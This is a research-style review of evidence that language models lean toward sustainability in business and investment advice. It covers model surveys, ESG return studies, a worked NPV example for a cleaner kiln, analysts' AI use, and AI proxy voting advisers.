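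If knowledge of climate science caused this lean, the lean should have been larger on climate change than on other topics. Reward scores have no natural unit, so each group's extra lean on climate is best compared with its own baseline. The ordinary reward models had a baseline lean of 0.52 and an extra lean of 0.86 on climate. The truth-trained models had a baseline of 0.050 and an extra lean of 0.016, which was not statistically significant. Their extra lean on renewable energy was significant (0.061), but their largest was on labour unions (0.182), where no comparable scientific consensus exists.

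This is weak evidence against the idea that truthfulness alone makes models favor sustainability. The Pythia models were tiny by current standards and may have learned little climate science. The statements they scored were political opinions, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned quirks of the training datasets instead of a general preference for truth. Researchers could ask a current model separately how much harm an initiative prevents and how much the company will earn from it. If the model estimated the harm accurately but overestimated the earnings, that would suggest that something other than scientific knowledge contributes to its high ratings.

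### Clues in the surveys

Li and Yu found no pattern by developer's country, although they tested only one model each from China and Europe. Kunkel and colleagues surveyed 31 models and also found no systematic link to country, size or release year. These results favour causes that developers share, and pretraining text is an obvious candidate. Ceron and colleagues studied eight policies and found that the balance of opinion in one pretraining collection had an average correlation of 0.96 with the balance in another.

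Models from different developers can also come to share a lean through post-training. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Liu and colleagues found that students picked up their teachers' political and other leanings even when the training tasks contained no explicit opinion questions. Some students came from different model families than their teachers, so a lean that began with one company's raters could spread to other companies' models. Kunkel and colleagues also name synthetic data as one reason models might converge.

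Larger models usually know more, so the lack of a link between model size and ratings is mild evidence that scientific knowledge is not the main cause. But even a small model may know enough to recognise that climate change is harmful, and more knowledge might not change its rating.

The strongest clue that post-training plays a role comes from the Sauerkraut models, a group of openly available models in the same survey. Several share a Llama base but gave noticeably different answers, and Kunkel and colleagues think differences in fine-tuning may be responsible. This would explain why models differ from one another, but not why most are more pro-sustainability than the public. The variants could have inherited a pro-sustainability lean from their base model, which fine-tuning then strengthened or weakened.

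GPT-5 and some other newer models rank environmental and social performance lower, which is harder to interpret. Possible causes include changes in post-training or in developers' principles, better reasoning about what drives a company's value, and training data with more research on investors, perhaps including the fund managers' survey itself. The trend is too inconsistent to choose between these explanations, since Gemini's materiality ratings rose between versions and the larger survey found no effect of release year.

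In Li and Yu's comparison of individual issues, models rated greenhouse gas emissions 0.91 points higher than the fund managers did on a scale from 0 to 4, but demographic diversity only 0.27 points higher and the treatment of suppliers 0.05 points higher. A general progressive lean should have raised the ratings for diversity almost as much as those for emissions. In the data Ceron and colleagues examined, texts on civil rights and gender equality were nearly as one-sided as those on the environment. Supporting texts on these two topics outnumbered opposing ones by 3.0 to 3.7 times in pretraining and by 34 times in the example answers.

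A preference for admirable-sounding answers does not explain the difference either, because treating suppliers fairly sounds at least as admirable as cutting emissions. Scientific knowledge of environmental harm is a better explanation, as is business writing that presents climate change as a financial risk. A model influenced mainly by the science might recommend the cleaner steel while predicting that the firm will lose money on it, whereas one influenced by optimistic business writing might recommend it on the grounds that higher sales will recover the extra €40,000.

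The models' answers on sacrificing returns suggest that both kinds exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer that no sacrifice is necessary might come from training on companies' accounts of their own successes. Claude Sonnet 4's answer that a small loss is acceptable is better explained by values acquired from other text or in post-training than by optimistic business writing.

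## When does the tilt lead to a wrong business decision?

If the greener of two options is also the cheaper one, a model that leans towards sustainability gives the same advice as a model that doesn't. The lean matters when a company has to give up money to help the environment. At the end of their study, Ontrup and colleagues say that a pro-sustainability bias could benefit the environment, but they worry about "balanced decision-making" when there is a real trade-off.

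The concern is justified only if the lean carries over from questionnaires to advice about a particular purchase or investment, and managers act on that advice. The questionnaires didn't test either condition, and the researchers acknowledge that they studied models' answers in isolation from real decisions. They cite two other works to support the concern, but neither is about a conflict between profit and the environment.

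A 2024 article by Preuss and co-workers discusses using language models for life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. According to Ontrup and colleagues, the article identifies five risks: transparency, misinformation and bias, limited training data, accountability, and sustainability. A life cycle assessment doesn't weigh environmental effects against profit, so a warning about bias in such assessments only indirectly supports concerns about pro-sustainability bias in business decisions. A model could overestimate or underestimate a factory's emissions.

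The other is a hiring experiment, *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), in which people played hiring managers and chose between pairs of candidates. Participants made 20 choices alone, 20 with recommendations from what they thought was an AI assistant, and 20 alone again. The assistant was really a short script. When a man and a woman competed, it always recommended the man to some participants and always the woman to others.

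When the candidates were similarly qualified, participants followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 8 of 294 participants reported a systematic bias. That count may be too low, because the question was optional and asked only whether they had noticed anything about the tool.

About half the participants also saw a reason for each recommendation, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." For the mixed pairs these reasons were false, because the script based its recommendations on sex. The reasons did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. When participants later chose alone, those who had seen no reasons tended to favor the same sex as the script, and those who had seen reasons tended to favor the other, though this result comes from only 130 participants.

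The experiment makes it plausible that a purchasing manager would follow slanted advice without noticing the slant, even when the stated reason for the advice is not the real one. But purchasing differs from hiring because a buyer may have good reason to consider emissions, while an employer should ignore a candidate's sex. A chatbot that recommends the cleaner steel also usually mentions that it is cleaner, which makes the slant easier to notice.

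### Is it true that sustainability pays?

Most of the models Li and Yu questioned predicted that companies with good ES performance would outperform. This belief has a long history in business research. In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Sustainable Finance & Investment*, Friede and colleagues analysed what was then by far the largest collection of studies on the subject and concluded that "Investing in ESG pays financially." Part of their evidence came from vote counts, which tally how many studies found a positive link, so a study that found a tiny gain counts as much as one that found a large gain.

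*Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance?*, a later review by Atz, Van Holt and colleagues, surveyed 1,141 papers and 27 earlier reviews published between 2015 and 2020. It found robust evidence that investing in sustainability improves companies' own financial performance. But shareholders' returns from ESG investing were on average indistinguishable from those of conventional investing, although one in three studies found them higher.

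Both answers can be true because share prices reflect expectations. If everyone expects a well-run company to earn 10 per cent more than its rival, its shares will cost about 10 per cent more, and a new buyer will earn the same return on either. Good management then benefits the company and its existing shareholders, but not the new buyer.

The company evidence is also a weak guide to any single project, because it averages over cheap improvements, such as better insulation, and expensive ones that never pay for themselves. Profitable companies can also afford more sustainability programmes, which may explain part of the link between sustainability and profit. A chatbot can therefore cite this research correctly and still be wrong to conclude that a particular investment will make money.

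*Drawing Up the Bill* (Alves, Krueger and van Dijk, 2025) is the broadest test of whether ESG ratings are linked to shareholder returns. It compared the returns of more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries between 2001 and 2020 with ratings from seven agencies, and found very little evidence of a link. The result was the same for different regions and periods, separate ratings for each part of ESG, upgrades and downgrades, and portfolios of the best-rated companies. In an earlier summary for the Dutch pension research network Netspar, Alves and colleagues (2022) advised "a healthy dose of scepticism" about claims of higher returns.

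Narrower studies find small effects in both directions. *Does ESG compliance lower the sensibility of portfolio strategies* examined 54 portfolios in six large stock markets from 2001 to 2023 and found that taking ESG into account tended to reduce average returns modestly. *The Cost of ESG Investing* (Lindsey, Pruitt and Schiller, 2022) calculated that a well-built portfolio can meet ESG goals with a negligible effect on performance, and also found some profitable strategies based on specific environmental criteria.

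There are fewer comparable figures than the number of papers suggests. A recent meta-analysis drew only 39 independent differences in annual return from 85 studies (Gasteiger, 2026, *Replication package for "No free ESG lunch?"*).

Rating agencies also disagree about which companies are good. If half the variation in a set of ratings were random error, a true effect of 1 percentage point would appear as about half a point. The near-zero results therefore don't rule out a small effect. Disagreement may also affect returns directly. Gibson Brandon, Krueger and Schmidt (2021) studied large American companies from 2010 to 2017 and found higher returns on the stocks that seven agencies disagreed about most, perhaps because investors want compensation for the uncertainty. Alves and colleagues, however, found little support in their global data for explanations based on ESG uncertainty.

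Broad scores may also obscure particular issues that do improve financial performance. Alex Edmans, one of the economists behind the fund managers' survey, found in earlier work that companies with highly satisfied employees outperformed. The review *Why Do ESG Disagree?* (2026) concludes that ESG seems to affect finances mainly indirectly, for example through the return investors demand and the quality of governance. A company could then benefit from cheaper loans even if its sales didn't increase.

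### Why green shares might earn less

Economic theory gives a reason to expect slightly lower returns from green shares. In *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2021) model a market in which some investors enjoy owning shares in green companies. These investors bid up the price of those shares, and a higher price for the same profits means a lower return.

Suppose a company pays €8 a share every year, forever. If investors require a return of 8 per cent, a share is worth €100. If they like the company's environmental record enough to accept 7 per cent, the price rises to about €114. Existing shareholders gain 14 per cent from that rise, but new buyers can expect a return of only 7 per cent a year.

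In the simplest version of the model, a share's alpha, the return beyond what its market risk would justify, is

alpha = −(d / a) × g

where d is the average strength of investors' taste for green holdings, weighted by wealth, a is their aversion to risk, and g is how green the company is. Green companies have a positive g and polluting ones a negative g. If d / a were half a percentage point, a company with a g of 2 would return 1 point a year less than its risk would justify, and one with a g of −2 would return 1 point more.

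Green shares can also act as insurance. If bad news about the climate leads governments to tighten emission rules, green companies should suffer less than polluting ones, and investors accept a lower return on an asset that holds up when others fall. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Does ESG investing improve risk adjusted performance* explains that, conversely, investors should demand a higher return from companies whose poor ESG scores make them riskier.

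Not all theories predict lower returns for green shares. *Dynamic ESG Equilibrium* (Avramov, Lioui and colleagues, 2023) treats sudden changes in demand for green assets as a separate risk. Green shares are more exposed to this risk, so investors should earn a higher return for bearing it. This counteracts the lower return caused by investors' preference for green shares, and the theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

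Under this theory, past returns can also mislead people. As green investing becomes more popular, the prices of green shares rise, but each rise lowers the return that later buyers can expect. Investors surveyed after several years of gains, or after a slump, may expect the trend to continue. Avramov and colleagues find that shifts in demand can lift the returns of green shares relative to polluting ones over long periods, so even a decade of data may not show what to expect next.

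### Models and investors can both be wrong

On this evidence, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were too confident when they predicted in every run that good ES performers would strongly outperform. The milder prediction that such companies would "outperform" is also doubtful as a general rule, but it was the most common answer among fund managers. Some managers may have had a commercial reason to believe it, since many ran sustainable funds. Others may have had in mind improvements that investors haven't noticed yet and that ratings wouldn't reflect.

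When the models answered as private investors, their forecasts may have been more accurate than those of Vanguard's clients. On average, the models expected ESG investments to trail the American market only slightly, while the clients expected a large shortfall. A small shortfall fits both the theory and the historical record better. The forecasts cover ten years from dates between 2021 and 2023, so nobody can check them fully until the 2030s.

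### A worked example

Suppose a brickmaker in the European Union needs a new kiln and has two to choose from. The cleaner one costs €10 million more, saves €0.6 million a year in energy for ten years, and emits 5,000 tonnes less carbon dioxide a year. The firm has to buy a permit for every tonne it emits, and the €0.6 million doesn't include what it would save on permits.

To compare costs today with savings later, the firm calculates the net present value (NPV), which is the value today of all future savings minus the initial cost. It uses a discount rate of 8 per cent, so €1.08 next year is worth €1 today. At that rate, €1 a year for ten years is worth (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) / 0.08, or €6.71. The NPV in millions of euros is then

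NPV = −10 + 6.71 × (0.6 + 0.005 × p)

where p is the value in euros of avoiding one tonne of carbon dioxide. The table uses €73.43 for the permit price and €300 for the damage to society, the two figures against which Kunkel and colleagues compared models' answers.

| What the appraisal includes | Benefit per year | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Energy savings only | €0.60m | −€6.0m |
| Energy and permits at €73.43 | €0.97m | −€3.5m |
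| Energy, permits and €0.6m for "reputation" | €1.57m | +€0.5m |
| Energy and damage to society at €300 | €2.10m | +€4.1m |

The cleaner kiln loses the firm €3.5 million. If a chatbot adds an unsupported €0.6 million a year for a better reputation, the loss becomes a small profit. The chatbot is wrong if it tells the managers that the kiln pays for itself.

Recommending the kiln could still be right. Over ten years the firm would avoid 50,000 tonnes of emissions, so the €3.5 million comes to about €70 a tonne beyond the permit price. Because the firm would avoid most of those tonnes years from now, this is equivalent to paying about €105 above the permit price for each tonne in the year the firm avoids it. The kiln breaks even when p is €178, so a firm should buy it if its policy is to value emissions at €200 a tonne, but not if its limit is €150.

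The size of the firm determines whether the sacrifice is small. Spread over ten years, the loss is worth about €0.52 million a year. For a company worth €500 million, that is roughly 10 basis points a year, around the most that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 usually accepted in Li and Yu's survey. For a company worth €50 million, it is more than 100 basis points, and none of the models typically accepted more than 50. A model that advised the smaller company to buy the kiln would be recommending a much larger sacrifice than it typically accepted in the survey.

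The number of tonnes cut should matter too. Li and Yu describe research by Heeb and co-workers in which private investors were willing to pay substantially for sustainable impact, but the amount was not sensitive to the size of the impact. If the cleaner kiln cut only 500 tonnes a year, with everything else unchanged, the cost beyond the permit price would rise from €70 to more than €1,100 a tonne. A manager or model that rated the kiln equally in both cases would be ignoring the most important figure.

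The €4.1 million gain to society also depends on the discount rate and on whether total emissions fall. The German Environment Agency's damage estimate gives much more weight to the future than a company's 8 per cent discount rate does. At a rate of 3 per cent, the gain would be €7.9 million. But the EU caps total emissions from the industries in its permit system, so if the brickmaker needs fewer permits, another firm can use them and total emissions may not fall. In that case, society gains only what the other firm saves by not cutting its own emissions. That saving is roughly the permit price, so society's result is also a loss of about €3.5 million. The EU cancels some surplus permits, which puts the true figure somewhere between that loss and the estimated gain.

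### How a lean gets into the figures

Current models can easily do the arithmetic, so a lean towards sustainability is more likely to affect what goes into the formula. The example suggests several ways this could happen, but it can't show how common they are.

The simplest case is when the chatbot invents benefits. A better reputation can be a real benefit, but only if it brings the firm money. If the brickmaker keeps 20 cents of every extra euro of sales, a gain of €0.6 million a year requires €3 million of extra sales each year. The sales department can judge whether that is realistic. Chatbots also often cite future regulation, which the firm can test in the same way. For higher permit prices alone to make the kiln profitable, the price would have to rise by about 21 per cent every year and exceed €400 by the tenth year. If a chatbot mentions regulation without a figure, the reader may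 assume that regulation is enough to make the kiln profitable.

Double counting is harder to notice because each item is real. Suppose the kiln's manufacturer had already included the cost of permits in its estimate of €0.6 million. Adding permits again would make the project look €2.5 million better than it is. It is also double counting to add the permit price to the €300 of damage in an appraisal for society, since both put a price on the same tonne. A single benefit can also be counted several times under different names, since "customer loyalty", "brand value" and "higher sales" may all refer to the same money.

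A model can also leave costs out. Installing the cleaner kiln might stop production for two weeks, and the workers might need training. If the kiln also needs a specialist maintenance contract at €150,000 a year, leaving it out hides a cost of €1 million. An omitted cost is harder to spot than a questionable benefit listed in the appraisal, because the reader has to know the business to notice that the cost is missing.

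The tilt can also lead to a wrong decision if the green project is judged by an easier standard, such as a lower discount rate or a longer life. A lower rate alone can't make the kiln's NPV positive, because ten years of energy and permit savings add up to only €9.7 million even without discounting. But with a rate of 4 per cent and a life of 15 years, the NPV becomes +€0.75 million. If the kiln really lasts 15 years, the firm should use that lifetime, but it should then also use the real lifetimes of the cheaper kiln and every other project competing for the money.

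There is a reasonable argument for lowering the rate slightly, but it doesn't justify halving it. Pástor and colleagues theorize that investors accept lower returns from green companies, so those companies can raise money more cheaply. If the cleaner kiln reduced the brickmaker's cost of capital by half a percentage point, the loss would shrink from €3.5 million to €3.4 million.

Finally, a model can deny that there is a trade-off. It might call the kiln a "win-win" without any calculation, or suggest a compromise that avoids the choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash made this mistake when it consistently answered Li and Yu that no sacrifice is necessary. This may be the most harmful mistake, because the managers never learn that they have a decision to make. They might have been happy to spend €3.5 million to avoid 50,000 tonnes, or found a cheaper way to do it.

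Small distortions can combine to produce a wrong decision. If an appraisal counts permits twice and adds half the reputation benefit (€0.3 million a year), the kiln appears to make a profit of almost €1 million, although neither mistake alone would make it look profitable.

### When advice is not green enough

A model biased toward sustainability can still undervalue it in a calculation. Most of the carbon prices that Kunkel and colleagues collected were well below the German damage estimate. Suppose the brickmaker's policy is to make any investment that benefits society more than it costs, with carbon valued at the agency's damage estimate. A model that used €100 a tonne instead would calculate a loss of €2.6 million and advise against the kiln. Under the firm's policy, the kiln would produce a gain of €4.1 million. A model would have to use a carbon price above €178 a tonne to reach the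 right answer.

Early in their paper, before they report any pro-sustainability bias, Ontrup and colleagues warn that biased models could put sustainable alternatives at a disadvantage. They cite Kuehne and Basler, who questioned models about utilities and infrastructure in 2024. The answers emphasised social aspects but often gave too little attention to both the environment and the economics. A model that answers this way could miss the kiln's emissions as well as its cost.

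The solutions that models propose are another concern. EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a study in which Hamish van der Ven and co-authors asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. The chatbots consistently suggested incremental measures instead of radical change. They emphasised what governments should do and played down the responsibility of businesses and investors. Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* differs slightly, reporting that the chatbots assigned businesses some responsibility but overlooked investors and finance. Newer chatbots did no better than older ones, though all date from early 2025 or before.

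This is consistent with the high ratings in the questionnaires, because a model can rate nearly every environmental programme it is shown highly and still propose only small ones when asked for ideas. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn mainly from historical text and so repeat established ways of thinking.

An incremental suggestion can be the right one. A brickmaker that asks how to reduce its gas bill doesn't need a plan to transform the economy, and whether society needs radical change is partly a value judgement. But some of the criticism is factual. Van der Ven was surprised by how often chatbots recommended public awareness and education, despite what he regards as overwhelming evidence that awareness campaigns don't work. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, he warns that people who accept such answers uncritically may reinforce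 ineffective efforts. He also fears that advertising in chatbots could one day let oil companies sponsor descriptions of climate change.

An ineffective measure can cost a company little in total but a lot per tonne of emissions avoided. Suppose the brickmaker asks how to cut its emissions and a chatbot suggests an awareness campaign for staff. If the campaign costs €50,000 a year and avoids 50 tonnes, each tonne costs €1,000, compared with €178 for the cleaner kiln. The firm would spend far less in total than it would on the kiln, but it would emit 4,950 tonnes more each year.

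## Has the tilt changed real decisions?

A study of stock analysts is the most direct evidence that models' lean towards sustainability has affected professional decisions. After analysts began using AI in their reports, their ratings favoured companies with high ESG scores more than before. But the shift was small, the finding is based on only 59 analysts, and AI may not have caused the change. Models have also begun to advise investors on shareholder votes, and their advice depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

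### Analysts who began using AI

Stock analysts at brokerage firms write reports recommending whether to buy or sell a company's shares. For the second half of their study, Li and Yu collected 32,516 reports that 811 analysts at 19 firms published in 2023 and 2024. They ran each report through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Pangram found AI text in 105 reports, or 0.3 per cent. It classed 29 of these as almost entirely AI-written and 33 as mainly human.

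Of the 105 reports with AI text, 73 (about 70 per cent) discussed ESG or sustainability, compared with 35.5 per cent of the others. At that rate, only about 37 of the 105 would have discussed it. The reports with AI text also had more sentences on the subject, an average of 4.4 compared with 1.3.

A model's bias toward sustainability could explain why reports with an ESG section contain more AI text, but so could analysts' dislike of writing about sustainability. ESG passages often just describe a company's policies, which makes them the easiest part of a report to write with a chatbot. If analysts wrote their own profit forecasts and used AI for the ESG section, reports with that section would contain more AI text even if the model had no bias. The comparison also doesn't adjust for report length or brokerage firm, and some firms may require an ESG section.

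The analysts' recommendations are better evidence, because they can affect what investors buy. Fifty-nine analysts had at least one report with AI text. Li and Yu counted each analyst as an AI user from the date of the first such report, and compared recommendations from before and after that date. The table shows the average ESG score, from the rating agency MSCI, of the companies in each group.

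| Recommendation | Before first detected AI use | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 4.17 | 4.52 | +0.35 |
| Sell | 4.34 | 4.45 | +0.11 |
| Upgrade | 4.24 | 4.49 | +0.25 |
| Downgrade | 4.29 | 4.45 | +0.16 |

ESG scores rose in all four groups, but only the increases for "buy" and "upgrade" are statistically significant. If AI had simply made analysts prefer companies with high ESG scores, the scores of companies they rated "sell" should have fallen, so part of the rise is probably unrelated to the analysts' opinions. Companies' scores may have risen over the years, or the analysts may have begun covering different companies.

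The increase for "buy" is 0.24 points larger than the increase for "sell", a comparison that removes a shift common to both. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.13 for this difference, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The difference between upgrades and downgrades is only 0.09 points, which could easily be due to chance.

### How large is the shift?

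Li and Yu also used a regression that deals with some of these problems. They scored recommendations from 1 for "strong sell" to 5 for "strong buy", and subtracted the median recommendation that other analysts had given the same company over the previous year. An analyst who says "buy" when the median is "hold" gets an optimism score of +1. The regression adjusts for lasting differences between analysts and between companies, for changes over time, and for company finances. It estimates that AI use changes an analyst's optimism by

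−0.412 + 0.0788 × ESG score

After an analyst starts using AI, their rating of a company with an MSCI score of 3 falls by 0.18 steps on average, while their rating of a company with a score of 6 rises by 0.06, so the gap widens by 0.24 steps. Since analysts can only move a rating by whole steps, this is equivalent to one company moving a full step relative to the other, for example from "hold" to "buy", in about a quarter of such pairs.

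Most of the change in this example comes from the lower rating of the company with the poor score. By this estimate, AI use raises ratings only for companies that score above 5.2, and the average company scores 4.45. Li and Yu's summary, however, says that analysts become significantly more optimistic about high-scoring companies and only slightly less optimistic about low-scoring ones. With scores from another agency, LSEG, the turning point was slightly below the average company's score. Both sets of scores therefore support a wider gap in ratings between high and low scorers, but which group's ratings moved more depends on the set used.

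The paper also reports the strength of the result inconsistently. Its text gives a t-statistic of 2.61 for the main coefficient, which would correspond to a p-value of about 0.01, but its table gives a p-value of 0.03. Both p-values are below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

Even if AI caused the whole shift, the new recommendations were not necessarily worse. Li and Yu tested whether analysts' ratings changed, not whether investors who followed them earned less. The tilt would be an error only if the companies with high scores did not deserve their better ratings.

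### Did AI cause it?

The first difficulty is identifying who used AI. Li and Yu chose Pangram because it can keep false alarms to at most 0.5 per cent of human-written texts. But at that rate, 32,516 human-written reports would produce about 163 false alarms, more than the 105 reports Pangram flagged, so the real rate must have been lower. Even at 0.1 per cent, about 33 of the 105 flagged reports would be false alarms, and some of the 59 classed as users might never have used AI.

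Pangram also misses analysts who ask a chatbot for ideas and then write the report themselves. If many supposed non-users were using AI, the comparison would normally understate AI's effect. Undetected use also makes the dates unreliable, because an analyst may have started consulting a chatbot long before their first flagged report.

The 59 analysts had fewer than two flagged reports each on average, yet the study counts every recommendation after an analyst's first flagged report as made by an AI user. Writing one or two reports partly with AI seems unlikely to change an analyst's judgement for years. The causal explanation is more plausible if these analysts used AI much more often than Pangram detected.

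Analysts also chose whether to use AI. The regression controls for lasting differences between them, so an analyst's long-standing preference for green companies can't explain the result. It doesn't control for other changes around the time of adoption. For instance, a brokerage firm might introduce an AI tool and a new line of ESG research in the same year. Li and Yu do not report whether the 59 analysts' ratings were already shifting before adoption, which would be a simple check.

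Models could plausibly influence analysts, though perhaps more through their claims about financial returns than through their values. In Kuhl and Bush's hiring experiment, people often followed slanted recommendations without noticing the slant. But analysts have more expertise than those participants and a reputation to protect, and Chen and co-workers, cited by Li and Yu, found that analysts put shareholder value first even on environmental questions. An analyst might therefore ignore a chatbot's praise for a company but take seriously its prediction that the company's good environmental record will raise profits.

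A large brokerage firm could settle the question with a trial that randomly assigns analysts to work with a chatbot, without one, or with a chatbot that leaves ESG out of its answers. If the first group favoured companies with high ESG scores more than the other two did, the model's treatment of ESG would be the likely cause. Each group would need about 900 recommendations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the analysts' study, assuming that ratings are independent of one another and vary as much as they did there. The firm could then track the shares to see which group gave better advice.

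Italy's ban on ChatGPT offers an easier but weaker test. Bertomeu and co-workers compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies, and found that the Italians' forecasts became less accurate during the ban. The same comparison could show whether the Italians' ratings of companies with high ESG scores fell, although the ban was brief and may have affected too few recommendations to reveal a change.

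### Language models as voting advisers

Shareholders vote at companies' annual meetings, sometimes on proposals from other shareholders, such as a request that an oil company publish its emissions. A big investor faces thousands of these votes and often buys recommendations from a proxy adviser. The largest adviser is Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). An article published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, estimates that about a quarter of mutual funds leave their voting entirely to ISS's recommendations.

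Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tested whether a language model could recommend votes on shareholder proposals. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the text of 5,185 proposals from 2009 to 2021, with the sponsor's arguments and the company's objections, and asked it to answer "For" or "Against". They then added the ISS guideline for that type of proposal, which was available for 4,566 of the proposals. Llama's answers matched ISS's recommendations on 71.7 per cent of proposals without the guidelines and 75 per cent with them.

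ISS supports most shareholder proposals, so a program that always answered "For" would have matched it more often than Llama did, on 74.1 per cent of the full set and 80.3 per cent of the proposals with guidelines. ISS is also an imperfect standard, since in 2010 it supported only 73 per cent of the proposals that its own guidelines endorsed without exceptions.

A model's lean is easier to see in how often it answers "For". Lee and Souther also tested Qwen3-Next 80B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows the percentage of proposals each adviser supported, calculated from Lee and Souther's counts.

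| Adviser | All proposals, models without guidelines | Proposals with an ISS guideline, models given it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.9% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 7.8% | 66.4% |
| ISS | 74.1% | 80.3% |

Without guidelines, Llama supported almost everything, while Qwen supported almost nothing. An investor who switched between them would have reversed most of its votes. The guidelines narrowed the gap between the models from 79 percentage points to 15, and they changed Qwen's advice much more than Llama's.

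These figures cover every kind of proposal, and about two-thirds of the proposals with guidelines concerned governance, such as whether a company should have an independent chair. Llama's high rate may therefore reflect a tendency to side with whoever makes a proposal rather than support for the environment.

Llama agreed with ISS on 69.5 per cent of environmental and social proposals, compared with 77.8 per cent of governance proposals. It agreed on 88 of 115 proposals on greenhouse gas emissions, 13 of 27 on renewable energy, and only 6 of 33 on animal welfare, testing and slaughter. But where they disagreed, Llama could have been either greener or less green than ISS, so these rates can't measure a tilt.

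Llama's support fell from 81.6 to 76.7 per cent with a prompt to vote as a fund manager with a duty to clients, instead of as an analyst at a proxy adviser, under the same guidelines. This fits the earlier finding that investor roles moderate models' support for sustainability.

### Could the model be right?

A model that often supports environmental and social proposals might be biased, or it might have detected real risks. To test this, Lee and Souther took proposals that had failed and counted the serious environmental and social incidents at each company over the following year. Companies later had 1.4 to 2 times as many incidents when Llama had recommended "For", depending on whether the calculation adjusted for proposal type. ISS recommendations did not predict these incidents, and neither adviser's recommendations predicted governance incidents.

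This suggests that Llama's support for these proposals was at least partly selective. However, the result comes from only about 300 proposals, and Meta released the model in December 2024, so its training text could have included news of the incidents it was supposed to predict. The prompt told it to use only information from before the company sent out its voting documents, but an instruction can't reliably stop a model from using what it learned in training.

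To check for such hindsight, Lee and Souther removed the names of companies and other organisations from the proposals. Llama's agreement with ISS hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the model had memorised ISS recommendations. The same check would be more useful on the incident predictions, because a famous oil spill is much more likely to appear in training text than a recommendation that ISS sells only to its clients.

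Predicting incidents is also different from predicting whether a proposal would help. Many proposals only ask a company to publish a report. A model could correctly rate a mining company as likely to pollute a river and still be wrong that another report would prevent the pollution.

### An adviser trained on share prices

An AI adviser can also lean the other way. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, built one that combines three machine-learning models to forecast how a company's share price will move in the three days around a vote, both if the proposal passes and if it fails. The adviser recommends whichever result has the better forecast. It is not a language model and has no written views to learn from.

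The researchers tested the adviser on 2,053 fairly close votes from 2020 to 2024. It supported 12 per cent of the shareholder proposals, while ISS supported 91 per cent and its main competitor, Glass Lewis, 69 per cent. The published percentages imply that the adviser opposed 52 of the 53 proposals on greenhouse gas emissions and climate reporting. Shareholders approved 17 of the 53.

The adviser also opposed most other proposals, including 71 per cent of management's own, so its lean against environmental proposals looks stronger than it was. After adjusting for who made the proposal and for the company's finances, Bakker and colleagues found that an ESG topic lowered the chance of support by about 7 percentage points, and this difference was only weakly significant.

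Three-day returns were about 1 percentage point higher when a vote went the way the adviser recommended than when it didn't. For a company worth €10 billion, that is €100 million. The figure combines all topics, so it doesn't show that climate proposals in particular reduce a company's value.

The adviser also ignores any benefit that investors don't expect to receive. It would judge the brickmaker's cleaner kiln by its energy and permit savings and leave out the damage to everyone else. Bakker and colleagues therefore present its recommendations as a way to measure what other goals cost, not as voting instructions. Following this adviser could be reasonable for a fund that has promised to maximise returns, but it would be an error for a fund that has promised its clients to support emission cuts.

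### Investors who hand over their votes

In January 2026, J.P. Morgan stopped subscribing to proxy advisers and began using its own AI system to guide its votes, according to Estin, Capuano and Fallati in *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, a memo from the communications firm Kekst CNC. The switch alone doesn't show whether the bank now supports more or fewer environmental proposals. The bank's instructions to the system may matter more than the underlying model, as instructions did for Qwen.

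The memo predicts that smaller investors will rely on ordinary chatbots, because few can afford to build their own systems. Its test asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in board elections from 2023 to 2025 in which an activist investor had put up candidates against the company's. On average, the chatbots fully backed the company in 37 per cent of contests, compared with 56 per cent for ISS. Companies won 59 per cent of them.

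These elections suggest another reason why a chatbot might support an environmental proposal, although they were not about sustainability. If chatbots tend to side with people who demand change at a company, they will support many green proposals simply because shareholders usually make them and managers usually oppose them. Proposals that ask a company to abandon a climate target could distinguish the two explanations, because a model that favours challengers should support some of them, while a model that favours sustainability should oppose them.

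When Estin and colleagues repeated the same question at different times and from different places, a given chatbot changed its recommendation at least once in 38 per cent of the contests. More than half of all answers cited the recommendations of ISS or Glass Lewis as a deciding factor. An investor who replaces a proxy adviser with a chatbot may therefore still be following the adviser's recommendations, but less reliably.

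A more ambitious idea is to have models vote as each investor would. Vanguard offered investors in some of its funds a choice of voting policies, but only 2 per cent of those eligible took part. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose that a language model learn each investor's preferences and estimate the probability that the investor would support a given proposal. The fund would weight these probabilities by the size of each holding and add them up.

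In such a system, a small tilt could decide a vote. Suppose one investor owns 70 per cent of a fund and has a 40 per cent chance of supporting a climate proposal, and another owns the remaining 30 per cent and has a 60 per cent chance. The fund's expected support is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60, or 46 per cent. If the model overestimates both investors' support by 5 points, its estimate for the fund is 51 per cent. A fund that casts all its votes with the majority would then vote for the proposal against its investors' wishes, while a fund that splits its votes in proportion would cast only 5 per cent of them the wrong way.

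The risk is greatest when a model has little information about an investor, because it fills the gaps with its own assumptions. Fulay and colleagues recommend asking investors in advance about themes likely to come up, such as climate policy, and checking the model's predictions against investors' real votes.

### When models act on their own

Analysts and investors can reject a model's advice, but a model that places orders or runs equipment itself acts without that check, so it matters whether its stated attitudes carry over into its actions. Abels and colleagues' games and the task of dividing a budget between a green supply chain and advertising both suggest that stated attitudes carry over only loosely.

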